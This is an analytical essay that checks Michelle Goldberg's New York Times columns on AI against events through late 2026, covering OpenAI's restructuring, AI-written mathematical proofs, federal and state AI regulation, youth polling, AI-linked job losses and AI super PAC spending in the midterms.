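Goldberg does not seem to have written about the attempt to oust Altman from OpenAI. A copy of her Times author page from July 2024 lists her columns back through 2023, and the entries from around that time are about Gaza, campus speech and the disgraced congressman George Santos, along with one about Musk and antisemitism. None of the one-line descriptions mentions OpenAI, Altman or AI, although the columns themselves could. Her colleague Dowd did write about the episode, calling it "a coup against Altman that collapsed" and saying it showed that the public was at the mercy of "Silicon Valley boys with their toys".

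Two years later Goldberg wrote that Altman had "restructured OpenAI into a for-profit company" in 2025. She is right about the direction of change, but omits that OpenAI had contained a for-profit business since 2019 and that the nonprofit still exists. The business originally capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Altman had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

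A charity still formally controls OpenAI, but its board and the company's had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 also suggests that the charity has little power in practice. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* had already concluded that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Goldberg could have made a stronger case from the failed dismissal than from the restructuring.

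### Altman's promises

Goldberg asks what people get in exchange for the "systematic degradation of much of the stuff that makes life worth living". She quotes a June 2025 essay in which Altman imagined that by 2035 the world might go "from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next". She then says that two of ChatGPT's most prominent innovations that year were "custom porn" and a shopping feature. OpenAI had announced both, but the erotica, meant for verified adults, was not yet available when she wrote.

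The contrast is funny but selective. In July 2025 OpenAI had also announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Since her column, AI has gone far beyond school contests. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On November 23 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science, and had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found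 with AI, also appeared that month. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859.

After these results, it's no longer reasonable to treat Altman's forecast as a joke. They aren't high-energy physics or space colonization, but he gave himself until 2035. Anyone repeating Goldberg's comparison today would have to mention the proofs.

Douthat, her former podcast partner, had warned the left about this months earlier. In *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026), he complained of a "dismissiveness of AI capacity that's increasingly detached from how fast the tech is moving". He found it odd that people who called the technology useless also warned that plutocrats would use it to oppress the world. He called the left's arguments, including local opposition to data centers over water and energy, "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent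 theme".

Douthat does not name Goldberg, and the complaint only partly fits her. Her list does jump from country music to electricity to psychosis. But she never says that AI can't do things, and she expects it to take jobs, so she can't think it is worthless. She made a narrower mistake about Altman's promises when she judged what AI might achieve by what OpenAI was selling to consumers that year.

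### If the promises came true

If AI does cure diseases and solve physics, that would answer Goldberg's question about what people get in return, and some of her other complaints would weaken. Engineers might make chatbots that handle delusional users safely, and cheap new energy would bring down electricity bills.

If AI became more capable, surveillance would get worse, because AI could be used to monitor more people and infer more about them. Fake videos would become harder to detect. Students would have even less reason to do their own work, unless schools changed how they teach and test.

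How much AI harms workers depends on who gets the money it makes. Douthat thinks the left has to choose between preserving human work, even where it is inefficient, and taxing AI's wealth to pay everyone an income. Goldberg hasn't chosen, but in her May column she objects that the United States lacks the "political infrastructure" to share the benefits, an objection that gets stronger as the benefits grow. *Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026), a reply written by the Trotskyist movement's own chatbot and published by the World Socialist Web Site, accused her of reaching only "tepid" reformist conclusions when the real issue was who controls AI. That is unfair to her diagnosis, since she mostly writes about control, though she does stop well short of proposing public ownership of the companies.

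Her objection to AI in the arts doesn't depend on how good the technology gets. If a song matters because a person made it, a better machine-made song is no substitute. She expresses this idea only in the words "basic humanity". Douthat, a conservative, states it more fully when he says he wants a left that believes human art and creativity "have more value than a machine-generated simulacrum".

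## Who does she think could restrain AI, and why has it not happened?

Goldberg thinks elected politicians could restrain AI, and in her May 2026 column she adds organized workers, who in some countries help decide how employers use it. She blames the lack of restraint in the United States on the industry's money, weak unions and a government too "sclerotic" to cope. Both columns came out before the November 2026 midterm elections, the first national test of what AI companies' political spending could buy.

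### Divided parties

Goldberg wrote in December 2025 that AI "divides both parties". Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had just proposed an AI Bill of Rights. It would make companies tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, give parents controls over chatbots, and limit the use of AI in mental health counseling. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted a moratorium on new data centers. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, was trying to attract them and had made their permits easier to get. He had also started a pilot program to get more state employees using AI, and he promoted Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania, which he calls the largest private investment in the state's history.

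Goldberg understands why a governor would welcome AI companies. They are rich, their industry is one of the few growing parts of the economy, and welcoming them makes a politician seem forward-looking. But most Pennsylvanians in the Emerson College poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and more of them expected it to harm the economy and the environment than to help. Even 59% of health care workers were pessimistic, though she thinks AI shows the most promise in their field.

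The same poll found broad approval of Shapiro. Goldberg reports this but doesn't draw the obvious conclusion that people can dislike a governor's AI policy and still support him because they care more about other things. That would explain a lot of political inaction on AI, even if super PACs had no influence.

### Trump's order against state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most of the rules come from the states. In 2025 House Republicans tried to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that Goldberg described as "attempting to override" state rules. "Attempting" is the right word. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal authority, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that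 Congress has authorized. A president can't do it by order, so Trump tried three indirect methods:

- The attorney general would form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- White House advisers would draft a national standard for Congress to pass.

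The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported more than six weeks later that it had still not appeared. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March, but Congress has not enacted them. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules "impliedly" preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether any of this would produce a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

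Colorado narrowed its AI law before a court could rule on it. The original law, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Ten months earlier, Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement. It will require companies to tell people when AI plays a role in decisions about things like jobs, loans and health care, but EPIC said it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but businesses had fought the original law from the start, and the state had already delayed it.

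Goldberg ended her December column with two questions for 2026: which party would speak for the Americans who want to restrict AI, and whether their hostility to it matters, "given all the money behind it." She thought the answers would show how much of a democracy Americans still have.

### The booing graduates

Her May column mostly addresses the question about money. When Eric Schmidt told graduates at the University of Arizona that AI would "touch everything", they booed him. A week earlier, at the University of Central Florida, a real estate executive named Gloria Caulfield had called AI "the next industrial revolution", and someone shouted, "AI sucks!" Goldberg also cites polling that found only 18% of Gen Z feel hopeful about AI, while almost half say the risks outweigh the benefits. In a Times poll, 47% of voters under 30 called AI "mostly bad", more than in any other age group.

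The 18% comes from a Gallup survey published in April. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* that hope had fallen nine points in a year and excitement 14 points, to 22%, while anger had risen to 31%. Goldberg's other Gallup figure, the 48% who thought the risks outweighed the benefits, leaves out that they were talking about AI at work, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *3 reasons kids hate AI*. That share had been 37% a year earlier, so the trend supports her even though the figure is narrower than she makes it sound.

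She also finds it telling that the generation "most exposed" to AI appears to like it least. In that generation, excitement fell faster among daily users (18 points) than among non-users, which fits her view that familiarity is making people like AI less. But daily users may have started out much keener, so they may still like AI more than non-users do.

Goldberg argues that as the public turns against AI, the industry's leaders spend heavily on super PACs and lobbying, which makes people dislike them more. The leaders also keep announcing that their inventions will cause mass unemployment. Goldberg argues that executives who "felt constrained by public sentiment" would be less likely to say such things, so these announcements show "how broken America's democratic feedback loop has become". She doesn't define the loop, but she seems to mean that public anger should reach politicians, who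 should then make companies behave better.

Goldberg's argument has gaps. An executive who predicts mass unemployment may believe it or may want to impress investors, and voters would be worse informed if he kept quiet. Goldberg also offers no evidence that political spending is "a big part" of the industry's unpopularity. Teenagers who refuse to use AI give other reasons, complaining that it devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is fake.

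There were also signs that the companies felt pressure. In April OpenAI published a paper proposing to shift taxes from wages toward profits and capital gains, and to create a public wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, dismissed it as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". If he is right, OpenAI thought it needed cover even though it had no intention of being regulated.

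### The 120,000 lost jobs

Goldberg writes that nearly 120,000 American jobs have been lost in connection with AI since 2025, a figure from the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards on the technology. Outsiders rarely know why a company cut a job, so such counts have to rely on what employers say, and employers have reasons to blame AI. Nearly 60% of hiring managers reportedly use it as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because stakeholders receive it better than the real reasons. Altman calls this "AI-washing", and Andreessen calls AI a "silver-bullet excuse". Altman and Andreessen have a stake in the technology's reputation, but the hiring managers were describing their own conduct.

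The count could also be too low, because a company that stops hiring beginners has no layoffs to announce. Lichtenberg cites a Harvard working paper on 62 million workers. At companies that adopted AI, junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters, mostly because those companies froze new positions. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month, a rate that would reach 120,000 in less than eight months.

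So 120,000 is a plausible order of magnitude, but it isn't a reliable count of the people AI has replaced. Goldberg's next sentence, about entry-level jobs disappearing, has better support. In late 2025 the unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.7%, higher than the national rate, which is unusual. Some economists attribute part of that to overhiring in 2021.

### Japan, Norway and trust in government

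Bharat Ramamurti, a former Biden adviser, told Goldberg that Japan uses public money and regulation to encourage companies to adopt AI that complements their workers instead of replacing them. In the Nordic countries, workers often have a formal role in deciding how employers use AI, and they can demand something in exchange for accepting it. Ramamurti said none of this has stopped progress there, and Goldberg adds that Norway had just introduced self-driving buses on public roads. American workers, by contrast, have little to bargain with, in his view, because the labor movement has been in decline since Ronald Reagan's presidency.

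This is a reasonable reply to people who say that any restraint means falling behind. But a few buses are weak evidence, and none of these countries has a company that competes with OpenAI or Google at the frontier. Their experience can show how to govern AI in a workplace, but it is less useful for governing the companies that build it.

Goldberg argues more broadly that Americans dislike AI partly because they don't trust their government to handle it. She cites Stanford researchers who compared 30 countries and found that confidence in the government to regulate AI was lowest in the United States. She adds that people elsewhere tend to feel better about AI when the state tries to make sure it benefits them. But Americans could both dislike AI and distrust their government's handling of it without the distrust causing the dislike. Someone who already hates AI will probably think the government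 is controlling it badly, and someone who distrusts every large institution will distrust both AI companies and regulators.

Ipsos's 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. This is awkward for Goldberg's theory, because if strong unions and active regulators were enough to make people comfortable with AI, Europeans should be fairly relaxed about it. Still, a continental pattern could hide Nordic exceptions, and nervousness isn't the same as hostility. A simpler explanation may be that people like AI better where it does more for them. Goldberg quotes Schmidt, who had written in the Times that Americans see AI as "a nuisance in their daily lives", while in China it has become more useful to consumers, but she doesn't pursue the idea.

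### Regulation or ownership

The World Socialist Web Site published a reply, presented as its chatbot's output, that attacks the Nordic example from the left. According to the reply, workers who bargain over AI are only negotiating the terms of their displacement, and a data center moratorium would not restore lost jobs or reduce the owners' wealth. Its demands are an end to AI layoffs, a shorter working week with no loss of pay, and the expropriation of the big technology companies, which would become public utilities under workers' control.

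The chatbot also wrongly says Goldberg acknowledges that AI and crypto super PACs have "outspent and outmaneuvered" the Democrats. She only quoted Politico's report that these groups were spending on candidates in both parties and in some cases rivaling the fundraising of established party groups.

Goldberg hasn't responded, but her column supports an answer. If the American government is as unresponsive as she thinks, public ownership would put AI in the hands of officials whom voters can't control, and for now those officials work for Trump. Nordic workers have gained some say over AI without owning the companies. A stronger objection than the chatbot's would be to ask how Americans could gain a similar say. Goldberg says the country lacks the necessary unions and institutions, then calls for "political action" without saying how anyone would rebuild them.

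### Which party speaks for AI's opponents?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that by October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Sanders went well beyond data centers in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

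The bill has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban would do much about most of the harms on Goldberg's list, such as insurers using AI to deny claims, because those harms don't require superintelligence.

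Republicans have no single position either. In Florida, James Fishback, a right-wing candidate for governor, called for a data center moratorium, while the industry's largest super PAC network funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, another Republican in the race, according to WYSU (2026). On September 29, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This is more than Goldberg's account of Trump's alliance with the industry suggests, though a company would not break any law by failing to keep its commitments.

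Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so they will have the first chance to write a statute, although Trump can veto it. They haven't always defended the states' power to regulate AI. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements that AI developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents.

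On November 19, about two weeks after the election, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave any stricter state law in place. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the election gave supporters of state laws more leverage. Congress has been slow. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

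### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it came from two networks with different aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Goldberg's description of oligarchs buying influence fits Leading the Future well, but she doesn't mention that some AI money was being spent in favour of regulation.

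The table shows some of the races where AI money had a chance to matter.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
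| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost |

Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, so quoting the full amount as AI spending would be inaccurate.

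Leading the Future had a much better record in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates it had backed when CNBC counted, 25 had won and only one had lost. But a super PAC can build a record like that by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes crypto groups doing this to reward allies and pad their win rates. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

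The New York primary was the most expensive fight. Leading the Future set out to beat Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost, though his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On the night he won, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026).

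Graham might well have lost in South Carolina without any AI money. The result looks like a clearer defeat for the industry because the Democrat, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", but Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night, and Republicans backed by either network mostly lost. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes AI as "rarely the headline issue" in the campaign.

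The ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting directly on data centers. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the same night. Only some places voted, so the results don't show how a national vote on AI would go, but they are hard to reconcile with Goldberg's fear that public hostility might not matter. Voters have had less success through Congress, which has neither restricted AI nor given Leading the Future the national rulebook it wants. In October, before any of these votes, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
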